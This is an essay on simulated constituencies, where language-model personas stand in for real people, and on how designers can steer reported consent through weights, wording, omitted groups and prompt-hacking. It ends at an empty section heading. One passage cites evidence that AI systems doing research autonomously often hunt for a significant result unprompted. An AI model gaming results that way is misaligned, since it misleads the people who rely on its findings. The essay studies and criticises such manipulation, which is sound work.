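# How the designers of simulated constituencies can steer the consent they report

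## What is a simulated constituency, and why would anyone ask one for consent?

A simulated constituency is a set of imagined people, played by a language model, whose combined answers stand in for those of a real population or group of stakeholders. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The designer of the simulation gives the model a description of a person, called a persona, and asks it to answer a question as that person. The designer repeats this with many personas and adds up the answers. When the question is whether to accept a proposal, the result is simulated consent, an approval rate that someone uses in place of asking the people concerned.

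Political scientists developed the technique as a cheap way to study public opinion. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act on human values and intentions, took an interest in it for a different reason. An AI system that serves millions of people needs answers to many questions they disagree on, and nobody can hold a vote on each one.

### Personas and silicon samples

Suppose a designer tells a model that the speaker is a 58-year-old retired machinist from Ohio who goes to church every week and votes Republican, and then asks about a higher fuel tax. The model continues the text with an answer that its training makes likely for such a speaker. If the designer swaps the machinist for a student in Seattle, the answer will probably change. The model extrapolates from what similar people have written and what others have written about them, without any record of either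 person's views. Everything the model receives before it answers is conditioning data, whether a few demographic facts, a life story, past survey answers or a briefing on the subject.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues turned this into a survey method in *Out of One, Many* (2023). For each real respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, they wrote a short first-person description based on the respondent's race, age, party and other traits. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, then completed each description with a vote. The result was a silicon sample, a data set with one artificial respondent for each real one.

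The statistical idea behind it is simple. The text a model learns from does not mirror the electorate, so the model's answer without any persona says little about the country. But if the model is right about how people of each background answer, a researcher can bring in the correct mix of backgrounds from outside:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_b P(\text{answer} \mid b)\,P(b)$$

Here *b* is a background. The model supplies the first factor, the chance of an answer given that background, and a census or a good survey supplies the second, the share of the population with that background. Argyle and colleagues reported that the artificial votes tracked the real ones closely, though Cummins later re-analysed the study to see how much of the match depended on its settings. A presidential vote is also easier to predict than opinion on a proposal nobody has heard of yet, because the training text is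 full of discussion of who votes for whom.

### From a proposal to an approval rate

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to schools and wants to know whether it should alert a parent when a pupil under 18 writes about self-harm. The designer first chooses the groups: pupils, parents and school counsellors. For each group, the designer writes a hundred personas, each with an age, a family situation and perhaps a paragraph of life story. The designer then words the question and sets the form of the reply, such as yes or no with a sentence of explanation. The designer runs the model once for each persona, or several times, since the same prompt can produce different answers.

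Suppose that 40 per cent of the simulated pupils say yes, 75 per cent of the parents and 60 per cent of the counsellors. To get one number out of three, the designer gives each group a weight, the share its answers have in the total, and adds up:

$$A = \sum_g w_g\,a_g$$

where $a_g$ is the approval rate in group *g* and $w_g$ its weight. With weights of 0.5 for pupils, 0.4 for parents and 0.1 for counsellors, the total is 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.06, or 56 per cent.

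The last step is to set the pass mark. If a simple majority is enough, the constituency has consented. If the rule requires two thirds, it has refused. It has also refused if the rule requires a majority within every group, because the simulated pupils said no. The designer's choices can therefore change the verdict even when the answers stay the same. Whatever the verdict, no real pupil, parent or counsellor has taken part.

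The designer can have the personas answer separately, have them debate and then vote, or ask a single model to work out what the parties would agree to if they bargained. The alignment proposals use the last two methods.

### Leike's simulated citizens

The most explicit plan came from Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI and presented the idea as his own, not necessarily the company's. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Leike (2023) separates the problem of making an AI system fit its user from the problem of deciding what everybody may use it for and how it behaves by default. He observes that technology companies mostly make the second kind of decision alone. OpenAI's staff wrote the content policy for its models and trained the models on it, and they often disagreed among themselves about the details, as one would expect with questions of values. Leike fears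 that commercial incentives will determine the answers if nobody builds a better process.

Leike's model for a better process is the mini-public, a small group of randomly selected citizens who study an issue, discuss it and reach a decision. Several countries have tried such groups on questions of national policy. He estimates that a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and it takes weeks or months. An AI developer may face millions of value questions and want a provisional answer in minutes. Citizens could write a constitution for an AI system, a document of principles that guides its training, but they could not also judge every training example to which a developer applies it.

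The plan has four steps. First, people collect questions whose answers depend on values, such as how a chatbot should respond to a politically sensitive request. Next, the developer hires participants from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, using AI assistants to look up facts, and records the discussions and outcomes. Each participant also writes a page or two about what shaped their views, such as their upbringing, political leanings and firm moral convictions. Leike prefers this to a list of demographic traits because people who share the traits often disagree. Then the developer trains a language model to imitate each participant's contributions, given that participant's background. Finally, when a new question arrives, copies of the model, each given a different background, deliberate on it, and some rule turns the deliberation into an answer.

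Leike imagines a button beside each of ChatGPT's replies that would let a user dispute the reply by starting a simulated mini-public on whether it was appropriate. The user could read the whole discussion or join it. If the mini-public decided against the reply, the case could go to human reviewers and then into training. The low price of generated text makes this conceivable. In early 2023, one of OpenAI's cheaper models produced text at about one two-hundredth of the price of a very fast typist on the US minimum wage. Leike estimated that a dollar could buy a deliberation that would take people tens of hours.

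He lists several candidates for the final rule. The simulated participants could argue until they reach a compromise. They could take an ordinary vote, perhaps with ranked options, although a plain vote tends to override a minority that feels strongly. Or they could use quadratic voting, in which each voter has a budget of credits and casting *n* votes on one question uses *n*² of them. Voters can then put more votes on the questions that matter most to them, but each extra vote takes more credits than the last. Quadratic voting invites a black market in votes in real elections, but the designer of a simulation can make trading impossible.

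Leike acknowledges several weaknesses. A bad rule for combining the views could spoil the whole exercise. Models carry over stereotypes from their training text. When a decision turns out badly, nobody can be held responsible because no person made it, and the developer can only debug the system. Most people would take no part and would have to trust technology they don't understand. To address some of these problems, Leike proposes testing the simulation against real mini-publics, which he regards as the measure closest to what matters and also the most expensive. The simulation is meant to avoid the expense of convening people, but developers would still have to convene some to show that replacing them does no harm.

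He thinks important decisions should always involve people, and he proposes simulation as a cheap approximation for the rest, not as a replacement for democratic institutions. He compares a simulated assembly with a few employees drafting a policy, and the case for simulation is much stronger against that alternative than against a real assembly.

### Agreements that nobody has to negotiate

A second route to simulated consent starts in moral philosophy. Contractualist theories hold that the right rules are those that people with different aims would agree to under fair conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies contractualism to AI and opposes the more familiar idea that an AI system should add up everyone's preferences and maximise the sum. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi lends that idea some support. If each person and the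 AI system satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice and hold the same beliefs, and if the system adopts any preference that everyone shares, then it must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that the conditions hold. A person may be unable to compare two options at all, and comparisons between people are harder still. Inferring and optimising the preferences of all humanity would be too much for any planner. They also argue that no developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial, and that a "tyranny of creator values" is more likely. They would rather have AI systems follow standards that the affected parties negotiate and that vary by role, much as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road and an assistant refuses to harm third parties.

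The parties may never reach an agreement, or even meet. One reply from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that an AI system could follow the norms people *would* agree to. No contract covers every case, so some guesswork about what the parties would have wanted is unavoidable, and it also reduces the number of real negotiations. A theory that began with actual stakeholders can therefore make use of simulated ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also call for democratic bodies with real authority over AI systems, arguing that there has to be a "we" before anyone can say what we endorse.

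*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from an ideal in which everyone affected by a decision negotiates an agreement with full information and unlimited time. Because this almost never happens, the paper argues that AI systems should approximate the agreement those people would reach, and put more effort into the approximation when the stakes are high or the situation is unusual. It ranks the methods by the resources they require. Actual bargaining, as in a citizens' assembly or a legislature, comes closest to the ideal and requires the most. Applying a ready-made rule requires the least. Virtual bargaining falls between them, with the system modelling what each party wants and simulating the deal they would strike.

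To say what a good deal is, they borrow a formula from the mathematician John Nash. The mutual benefit of an arrangement *x* is the product of what each of the *N* affected parties gains from it:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

where $\Delta u_i(x)$ is party *i*'s gain compared with having no agreement. Multiplying favours balance. If two parties each gain 4, the product is 16. If one gains 9 and the other 1, the product is only 9, even though the sum is larger. An arrangement that leaves somebody with no gain at all scores zero. The system then picks the method *m*, from the set *M* of those available, with the best expected result after costs:

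$$\max_{m \in M} \; E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

Here $x_m$ is the arrangement that method *m* produces, and *C* covers computation, storage and the effort of collecting information from people. A simulated negotiation is worth running when the information it provides about the parties' gains improves the outcome by more than *C*.

Levine and colleagues tried a small version using only prompts. They wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open the protected file of a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. In the hard half, the agent had to break a common rule to bring about the mutually beneficial result. In the easy half, the rule and the imagined bargain called for the same action. They tested four prompts, one of which simply asked for a verdict. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones.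 Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right on both, but produced the most text. Letting the model choose its method saved much of the effort while keeping accuracy high.

The researchers wrote the cases and decided which answers were right. For the hard cases, they took the right answer to be the one that a simulated bargain would uncover. The near-perfect scores therefore show that models can carry out the reasoning when told to. They don't show whether the collaborator would have agreed, because the experiment had no collaborator to ask. Instead of using a panel of personas, it had one model imagine all the parties within a single answer, which is about the smallest constituency possible.

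### The case for keeping models out of the vote

Both approaches have practical advantages. A simulation costs little, finishes in minutes and can handle more questions than any assembly could. Leike adds that the developer can publish the discussions and include viewpoints not represented in the room.

None of this answers the objection that Lazar and Manuali (2024) raise in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* against using language models in democratic procedures, including as representatives that predict how voters would choose. They argue that some parts of the democratic process are valuable apart from their results, and that a society loses this value when it automates them. They add that where power is unequal and people disagree deeply, people need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile their interests, and models could displace those procedures. So they want models kept "well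 clear" of formal democratic decisions. They are more open to using models in the informal public sphere, to help people find information, form publics and hold leaders to account.

The disagreement is about what consent is for. If a vote matters because it tends to find the outcome that suits people best, an accurate simulation keeps most of its value, and the open question is whether the simulation is accurate. But even a perfect simulation leaves out people's own say in the rules that bind them, which may be the reason a vote matters. Leike comes close to conceding this second point when he lists the absence of real participants as a major weakness in the plan's legitimacy.

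The two sides may be closer than this suggests. Lazar also co-wrote the resource-rational proposal with eleven others, which is no contradiction, because an agent deciding whether to open a colleague's file is not passing a law. The difficult cases fall between these two, such as a chatbot's content policy. The policy is formally a company's private business, but it governs what a very large number of people can get the chatbot to do. A company that says a simulated public approved the policy is claiming some of the authority of a vote.

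### Where the designer decides

Leike's plan would let users turn the simulation's "knobs", as he calls the adjustable parts, and watch the result change. Before any user touches them, the designer has set them all:

1. The proposal. The designer picks which question goes to the constituency, words it, and says what will happen if the answer is no.
2. The groups. Someone has to settle who counts as affected, and so who the *N* parties in a bargain are.
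3. The personas. The designer chooses how many to write and what each description contains, from three demographic facts to two pages of life story.
4. The briefing. Personas that deliberate need facts and arguments, and the designer or an AI assistant selects them.
5. The model and its settings. These include how much randomness to allow, how many runs to make and, in a plan like Leike's, whose recorded deliberations to train on.
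6. The format. Personas can answer alone, debate or bargain, and the designer can make them more eager to compromise than the people they represent, which Leike considers while warning that it makes the simulation less faithful.
7. The point of comparison. A bargain measures gains against what happens without an agreement, and the designer has to say what that would be.
8. The weights and the method of counting.
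9. The pass mark.
10. The report. The designer decides which runs to publish, how much of the discussion to show, and whether a person reviews the verdict before anyone acts on it.

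## How can a designer change the verdict without falsifying anything?

The approval rate in the school chatbot example was a weighted sum of the groups' answers, and every term in such a sum depends on the designer's choices. Call one complete set of those choices, from the model to the weights, a configuration and write it as $\varphi$. The approval rate is then

$$A(\varphi) = \sum_{g \in G(\varphi)} w_g(\varphi)\,a_g(\varphi)$$

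The designer sets the list of groups $G$ and the weights $w_g$ directly. The model produces the simulated approval $a_g$, but changing the wording or the life stories in the personas may well change it. The designer can therefore choose the value of $A(\varphi)$ and still report it truthfully.

### A charge that fails by 1.4 points

In an invented example, a regional authority wants to charge drivers for entering the city, and will go ahead if at least 50 per cent of a simulated constituency approves. Urban residents have a weight of 0.30, and 62 per cent of them approve. Suburban residents have a weight of 0.50, and 48 per cent approve. Rural residents have a weight of 0.20, and 30 per cent approve. Weighted approval is 18.6 + 24 + 6, or 48.6 per cent, so the charge fails.

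The designer now reconsiders. The weights reflect where people live, but rural residents seldom drive into the city, and weighting by trips would move 0.05 from the rural group to the urban one. The question also omits a true and relevant fact, that the money will pay for buses. Suppose that mentioning it adds 3 points in every group. Perhaps the charge hardly affects rural residents, in which case the designer could leave them out and rescale the other two weights to add up to one.

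| Configuration | Weights (urban / suburban / rural) | Approval, per cent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 / 0.50 / 0.20 | 62 / 48 / 30 | 48.6 |
| Weights by trips | 0.35 / 0.50 / 0.15 | 62 / 48 / 30 | 50.2 |
| Buses mentioned | 0.30 / 0.50 / 0.20 | 65 / 51 / 33 | 51.6 |
| Rural group left out | 0.375 / 0.625 / none | 62 / 48 / none | 53.25 |
| Buses mentioned, rural group left out | 0.375 / 0.625 / none | 65 / 51 / none | 56.25 |

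Any one of the changes is enough to change the verdict, and the designer could defend each of them in public. Moving a share $\delta$ of the weight from group *h* to group *g* changes the total by $\delta(a_g - a_h)$, here 0.05 × 32, or 1.6 points. Weights therefore matter most when the groups disagree sharply, which is also when the authority has most reason to ask for consent. This calculation doesn't determine which weights would be fair. A wording that lifts every group equally lifts the total by the same amount, whatever the weights are.

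A stricter rule does not always prevent a designer from steering the verdict. If the charge needed a majority in every group, it would fail in the original configuration because suburban and rural residents would not give it one. But if the designer mentions the buses and leaves out the rural group, the charge passes under that rule too.

The designer can also change which option the personas take to be the status quo. Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave GPT-3 a hundred personas with randomly chosen views on road safety and asked each one to divide a budget between safer cars and safer highways. No persona chose to spend 60 per cent on cars and 40 per cent on highways when the question presented the options neutrally, but that split became the most common choice when the question described it as the current budget. The 1988 human study that Horton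 was imitating had found that people also favour the status quo, so even a faithful simulation would let the designer influence the result in this way.

### Trying twenty configurations and keeping one

A designer who has no idea which changes will help can still get a better result by trying several configurations and keeping the best. Suppose that the results of all the reasonable configurations for the road charge follow a normal distribution around 48.6 with a standard deviation of 4 points. The 4 is an assumption for the sake of the example; the real spread has to be measured. A configuration picked blindly then has about a 36 per cent chance of reaching 50. The highest of 20 independent results lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

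$$E[\max] \approx 48.6 + 1.87 \times 4 \approx 56$$

At least one of the 20 almost certainly passes. More attempts bring smaller and smaller gains. The best of 100 would average 58.6 and the best of 1,000 about 61.6, so this kind of search would still not reach a pass mark of two thirds.

Real configurations are seldom independent. Twenty wordings of one question, put to one model with one set of personas, share whatever bias that model and those personas have. If every pair of results has the same correlation $\rho$, the expected maximum becomes

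$$E[\max] \approx 48.6 + 1.87 \times 4 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

If the errors in the 20 results have a correlation of 0.5, the best result averages 53.9, and if the correlation is 0.8, it averages 51.9. The shared part of the error moves all 20 results up or down together, so choosing among them can't exploit it. A designer who wants a wider range of results to choose from has to vary something the 20 have in common, such as the model.

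A designer can also search systematically. Suppose there are ten choices with two options each, and each choice moves the total up or down by 1.26 points, independently of the others. The results of the 1,024 configurations then have a standard deviation of about 4 points, as before, and the highest is 61.2. A designer can find the configuration that produces it in eleven runs, one to start with and one to test each choice separately. Real effects won't add up this neatly, but a designer who learns from each run will usually do better than one who draws at random.

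Adding personas does not correct for the designer's choices. The usual margin of error for a result near 50 per cent is about 3 points either way with 1,000 personas and about 0.3 with 100,000. With the larger number, the designer could report 51.6 per cent with a margin that excludes failure. But that margin covers only chance variation in the personas and answers drawn from the same configuration, not the 3 points that came from mentioning the buses.

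Repeating the run will not necessarily expose the selection either. A second run would probably land near 48.6 per cent if the best of 20 reached 56 through random variation between runs, but it will give about 56 again if the configuration produced that figure. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a hypothetical researcher who uses a language model to judge from food diaries whether a diet programme has reduced what people eat. The first prompt shows no effect. The researcher rewords the instructions, changes the output format, adjusts the randomness and reruns until an effect appears, then publishes only that configuration. Readers can rerun it and may well get the same answer, because the researcher chose it for giving that answer.

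### Three designers and one published result

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each publish the same simulation of the road charge, with the same prompt, the same weights and the same 52 per cent approval.

Ana wrote one configuration, ran it once and published the result. Her wording happens to favour the charge, but she doesn't know it, so her error is honest.

Ben's first run gave 47 per cent approval, which surprised him, so he read the answers. Some rural personas had complained about losing a bus route that doesn't exist. He corrected the briefing and shortened a clumsy question. The next run gave 52, which looked sensible, so he stopped. Each correction was an improvement, but Ben had still selected a result without noticing, because if the first run had given 52, he would never have read the answers closely and would have missed any mistakes that pushed approval up.

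Carla ran 20 configurations because she wanted the charge to pass, and kept one that passed.

The three differ in their unpublished runs and their reasons for stopping, and a description of the final configuration includes neither. An outsider who tried similar configurations might find that 52 is unusually high, but that would count against Ana as much as against Carla.

Ben's case is probably the hardest to prevent, since he would pass any test of good faith. In *Prompting Considered Harmful*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, Morris (2024) argues that researchers may select prompts this way without bad intent, and even without realizing it. Her examples include trying dozens of prompts without reporting how many failed, and not checking whether a slight change to the successful prompt would alter the result. Delegating the work to AI may not help, since Thomas and colleagues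 cite evidence that AI systems doing research on their own often search for a significant result without being told to.

Anyone who builds a simulation has to adjust its prompts to some extent, and whether that is wrong depends on the criterion used. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, revised their prompts to get more valid answers, that is, answers that matched one of the permitted options. A prompt revised this way may still shift opinion, but nobody chose it for the direction of the shift. Horton adjusted weights instead. He simulated players who cared only about fairness, only about the total payoff or only about themselves, and looked for the mixture that best matched how real people had divided money in a published experiment. The best match was about 15 per cent fair, 32 per cent efficient and 52 per cent selfish, and he suggested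 trying that mixture on other games. His criterion was how well the simulation matched human behaviour that was already known. Ben and Carla used the verdict on the road charge to decide when to stop adjusting.

### Fitting the constituency or fitting the proposal

Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people make it their target. Simulated approval is a measure of how many real residents would accept the charge if someone put a stated question to them. Call that share *T*, and let $B(\varphi)$ be the error that the configuration adds:

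$$A(\varphi) = T + B(\varphi)$$

Rewriting a persona doesn't change any resident's mind, so *T* stays the same. A designer who picks the configuration with the highest approval is therefore picking the one with the highest *B*, and its entire gain over the average configuration comes from *B*. That gain might happen to cancel an error in the other direction, but the designer can't tell from the approval rate alone whether it has.

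Suppose the authority instead changes the charge by exempting hospital visits, and simulated rural approval rises from 30 to 40 per cent. With the original weights, the total becomes 50.6 and the charge passes. Negotiation is meant to produce changes like this. Legislators amend bills to win votes, and the alignment proposals that simulate a bargain call for the system to look for an arrangement that every party can accept. If rural residents would actually welcome the exemption, *T* has risen along with *A*.

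The designer can still overdo it. Suppose the authority tests fifty drafts of the charge on the same personas and keeps the most popular. Some drafts do well because people would like them, and others because the model misjudges how people would react. If real approval varies across the drafts with a standard deviation of $s_T$, and the model's error varies independently with a standard deviation of $s_B$, both following normal distributions, then the expected share of the winning draft's advantage that is real is

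$$\frac{s_T^2}{s_T^2 + s_B^2}$$

With 3 points of real variation and 4 points of error, the share is 9/25, or 36 per cent. When the designer varies only the configuration, both $s_T$ and the share are zero. A designer can therefore gain some real consent by changing the proposal to suit the constituency, with the amount depending on the simulation's accuracy, but none by changing the simulated constituency to suit the proposal.

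The bus example shows how easy it is to confuse a change to the proposal with a change to its wording. The authority changes the proposal if it commits to spending the money on buses because the personas liked the idea, but it changes only the wording if it had planned to do so all along and just moved that fact into the question. The prompt is the same in both cases, and the only difference is in the authority's commitment, which is outside the simulation.

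### From p-hacking to prompt-hacking

This problem is closely related to what statisticians call p-hacking. A researcher who tests for an effect usually accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding one that isn't there. Across 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent, and a researcher who reports only the false alarm appears to have made a discovery. Thomas and colleagues illustrate the damage with Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University. Its findings on eating habits influenced public policy before investigators found that it had often sliced and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared, and journals retracted eighteen of its papers.

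Wansink's laboratory at least had to recruit people and feed them. Horton saw in 2023 that simulation removes this constraint. The experiments in his paper cost about $50 in total, and he worried about researchers searching through results when a new experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Writing the variations has since become easy too. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) points out that anyone can now ask a coding agent to reproduce a published analysis and add whatever variations they like. She means this as a way to test robustness, but a designer could use the same agent to look for the one variation that passes.

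Morris seems to have coined the term "prompt-hacking" in 2024. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, developed the comparison with p-hacking and added a more specific term, PARKing ("Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes"), for systematically changing a prompt until the output agrees with a hypothesis the researcher already holds. In a 2026 revision of Horton's paper, Horton, Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning warn under the heading "It is easy to 'prompt hack' AI experiments" that researchers may try many prompts and report only the favourable results. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, applies an older statistical term, analytic flexibility, to the simulation of human data.

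Kosch and Feger think the new practice is worse than p-hacking. They argue that p-hacking misuses statistical tools that are neutral in themselves, while a language model carries biases from its training, so even correct use can't guarantee a valid result. They advise against using language models at all for most data analysis. Their paper is an opinion piece and contains no experiment. Their objection about bias would apply to Ana's single run as much as to Carla's twenty, so it is a reason to distrust simulated consent in general, but it is little help in estimating how much a designer gains by searching.

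### How often the search succeeds

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured this for a neighbouring use of language models, the labelling of texts. Social scientists ask a model to decide, for example, whether a sentence from a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing, and then test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. LLM hacking, in the paper's terms, is any case in which the choice of configuration leads to a wrong conclusion, whether the researcher intended it or not. ("LLM" stands for large language model.)

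The paper distinguishes LLM hacking, which manipulates the production of data, from p-hacking, which manipulates the analysis of data that already exist, for instance by dropping outliers. The two risks add up, and a simulated constituency is open to both. Wording and personas shape the simulated answers $a_g$, while weights and omitted groups shape what the designer does with those answers.

Two of the definitions fit the three designers well. Let $\theta^*$ be the correct conclusion, $\hat\theta(\varphi)$ the conclusion that configuration $\varphi$ gives, and $\Phi$ the set of reasonable configurations. The *risk* is the chance of a wrong conclusion when someone picks a configuration at random:

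$$\text{risk} = P_{\varphi \sim \Phi}\left[\hat\theta(\varphi) \neq \theta^*\right]$$

Ana runs this risk. Hacking, by contrast, is *feasible* if at least one configuration in $\Phi$ gives the particular wrong conclusion that somebody wants, which is what Carla needs. Ben, who makes a few changes and stops when he is satisfied, is somewhere between the two.

Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and treated the human labels as correct. From these they built 2,361 hypotheses, each about a difference between two groups of texts. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels, using five to seven prompts per task. The researchers then ran the same regression on the human labels and on each model's labels, and checked whether the results agreed on statistical significance. They set the models' randomness to zero, so the differences came almost entirely from the choice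 of model and prompt.

On an average task, a careful researcher who picked one of the best models and a sensible prompt would reach the wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time. With the smallest models, the risk was 50 per cent. It was much easier to get a wrong conclusion on purpose. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one configuration produced a significant one in 94.4 per cent of cases. Where they did show a difference, at least one configuration hid it in 98.1 per cent of cases, and at least one found a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3 per cent. At least one configuration also gave the correct conclusion in more than 96 per cent of cases. The researchers conclude that nobody could reliably tell a manipulated analysis from a legitimate one afterwards.

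Those figures assume that the designer can use any of the 18 models, including some very small ones that a reviewer might question. With only the seven best, a false difference was still available in 69.7 per cent of cases. Each of these models produced a false difference between 26 and 30 per cent of the time. If every combination of model and prompt had erred independently at that rate, at least one of the 35 or more combinations would have produced a false difference practically every time. In about three cases out of ten none did, so on some questions the designer has no false difference to select. This is evidence that the combinations tend to err together.

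Results near the threshold were the most prone to error. When the human labels gave a result just short of significance, the models produced a false difference almost 70 per cent of the time. A charge at 48.6 per cent with a pass mark of 50 is similarly close, and so, presumably, are many proposals for which somebody would want a simulated verdict. But errors were also common far from the threshold, so a wide margin offered only partial protection.

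The study is a limited guide to simulated consent. Its models date from 2024 and 2025, and the larger ones made fewer errors, though the improvement slowed as the models grew. Labeling a sentence is also a different task from playing a rural resident. And the researchers could tell errors from correct conclusions because they had human labels for every text. The authority in the road-charge example needed a simulation because it has no such record of what its residents think.

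## How far do small changes of wording and settings move simulated opinion?

The road-charge example assumed that the results of reasonable configurations vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. Several researchers have varied the configuration of simulated surveys, but most measured fidelity, meaning how closely the simulated answers resemble real ones. Fidelity and approval can change separately. If a new prompt moves 5 of every 100 personas in each group from no to yes, approval rises by 5 points, but the differences between groups stay the same. If personas with equal weights swap answers at random, approval stays the same, but the answers no longer match the people the personas represent.

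### Eighty-five people simulated 252 ways

Jamie Cummins reports the most direct test in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*. Cummins started with 85 people who had completed two questionnaires from social psychology. One contains six statements about whether people generally get what they deserve. The other asks people to rate their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans from 1 to 10, and the score is the difference between the two ratings.

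Cummins then had nine language models answer as each of the 85, with three amounts of demographic information (none, age and gender only, or an extensive profile). The models received the questions all at once, one questionnaire at a time, or one question at a time. Some models have a temperature setting. At 0 they nearly always choose the most likely next word, and at higher values they choose unlikely words more often. Others have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Cummins tried four temperatures or two levels of effort, depending on the model, which made 252 configurations in all.

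A researcher might use such a simulation to find out whether people who believe in a just world also tend to favour one group. A correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. The correlation was 0.26 among the real participants, but the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One researcher could therefore have reported a moderate negative link and another a strong positive one about the same 85 people. The average over all the configurations was 0.21, close to the human figure.

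The closest single configuration gave a correlation of 0.24. It used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with an extensive profile, one question at a time and a temperature of 1. When only the temperature was changed, the correlation was −0.18 at 1.5, 0.00 at 0.5 and 0.17 at 0.

Chance probably explains some of the movement in these four numbers, which rise and fall without any pattern. A correlation based on 85 people has a standard error of about 0.11, so two independent samples from the same source would often differ by 0.15 or more, though seldom by 0.4. Cummins also chose this example because it came closest to the human result, so almost any change was bound to make it look worse. Each configuration simulated each participant only once, so it is unknown how far rerunning it unchanged would have moved the result.

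Chance can't explain the whole range, however. Cummins looked separately at the 31 usable configurations with a temperature of 0, where reruns should differ least. Their correlations covered the same range as the full set, from −0.40 to 0.78.

One of Cummins's two other measures of fidelity was whether the simulation ranked the participants in the right order, from lowest score to highest. Here too, a correlation of 1 would be perfect. The best configuration reached 0.40 on the just-world questionnaire and 0.22 on gut feelings. The worst were below −0.2 on both, which means they tended to reverse the order. More demographic information generally helped a little.

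The other measure was the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that scores would have to move along the scale to turn the simulated distribution into the real one. On a scale of length 1, two random halves of the human sample were 0.05 apart on the just-world questionnaire, while the simulations were on average 0.19 away from the humans. Of the three measures, this one is the most closely related to approval, because the error in the average score cannot exceed the distance. But it doesn't show the direction of the error, so a distance of 0.19 could come from a simulation that was too favourable, too unfavourable or too uniform.

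How well a configuration did on one measure said little about how well it did on the others. Configurations that ranked people better on the just-world questionnaire even tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the link between the two questionnaires. A designer who claims to have used "the most accurate configuration" therefore has to say which measure it was most accurate on.

### The human benchmark is noisy too

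The human correlation of 0.26 comes from only 85 people, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45. To see how much the small sample mattered, Cummins split the participants at random into two halves, used the correlation in one half to predict the correlation in the other, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 when the simulations were used for the prediction. By this test, a typical simulation predicted the human correlation about as well as another sample of forty or so real people.

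This is a serious qualification, since many configurations that miss 0.26 may be no further from the truth than a small human survey would be. But chance in who was recruited can't explain the differences among the configurations, because they all simulated the same 85 people. Whatever the true figure is, a designer can still get results from −0.40 to 0.78 by choosing the configuration.

The same test also shows how much it helps to have many configurations to choose from. On average, 45 per cent of the configurations beat the human half in any one split, but at least one did so in 99.7 per cent of splits. The most successful configuration beat the human half in 89 per cent of the splits where a comparison was possible. Its prompt contained no demographic information, so it can hardly have succeeded by simulating those particular people.

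### A published test repeated 66 ways

Cummins's second study returned to *Out of One, Many*, the paper that introduced silicon samples. In one of that paper's tests, Argyle and colleagues hid one of a survey respondent's answers, gave GPT-3 the others in the form of an interview, and had it supply the missing one. They wanted to know whether the simulated answers would correlate with people's other characteristics as the real answers did, for example whether church attendance would be as strongly related to party as it is among real Americans.

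Cramér's V measures how strongly two sets of categories are linked, from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. A researcher calculates it for every pair of survey items in both the human data and the simulated data, then correlates the two lists. A high correlation means that the strong links among real people are also the strong ones in the simulation. The correlation was 0.72 for the original GPT-3 sample.

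Cummins repeated the test on 500 respondents with four newer models, several temperatures or levels of effort, and two amounts of background information. The prompt was the original interview, a short narrative or a list of bullet points. Of the 66 configurations, 13 gave no complete result because models refused to guess a respondent's gender, age or race. In the other 53, the correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

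The top of that range is less certain than the bottom. Among configurations with at least 100 complete respondents, the highest value was 0.78, so the 0.84 must come from a configuration with fewer than 100. The lowest value under the same restriction is still 0.23. When Cummins dropped gender, age and race as answers to predict, all 66 configurations became usable and the range widened to between 0.01 and 0.86.

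Citing only the low end or only the high end of the range would be selective. The average absolute error in Cramér's V was 0.05 for the original sample and 0.08 to 0.19 for the 53 alternatives. Part of that advantage may come from the original's larger size (about 2,400 respondents), because Cramér's V tends to come out too high in small samples. Still, the test gives no reason to think that Argyle and colleagues' match was an accident that any other setup would have missed. It does show that their success with one configuration can't be generalised to all silicon samples.

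A good result on one question also does not transfer to the next. GPT-3.5 with full information and a temperature of 1.5 performed best here but ranked in the bottom third in the first study. In that study, even a configuration that fitted half of the participants almost perfectly failed on the other half.

### Answer order, labels and the way a persona begins

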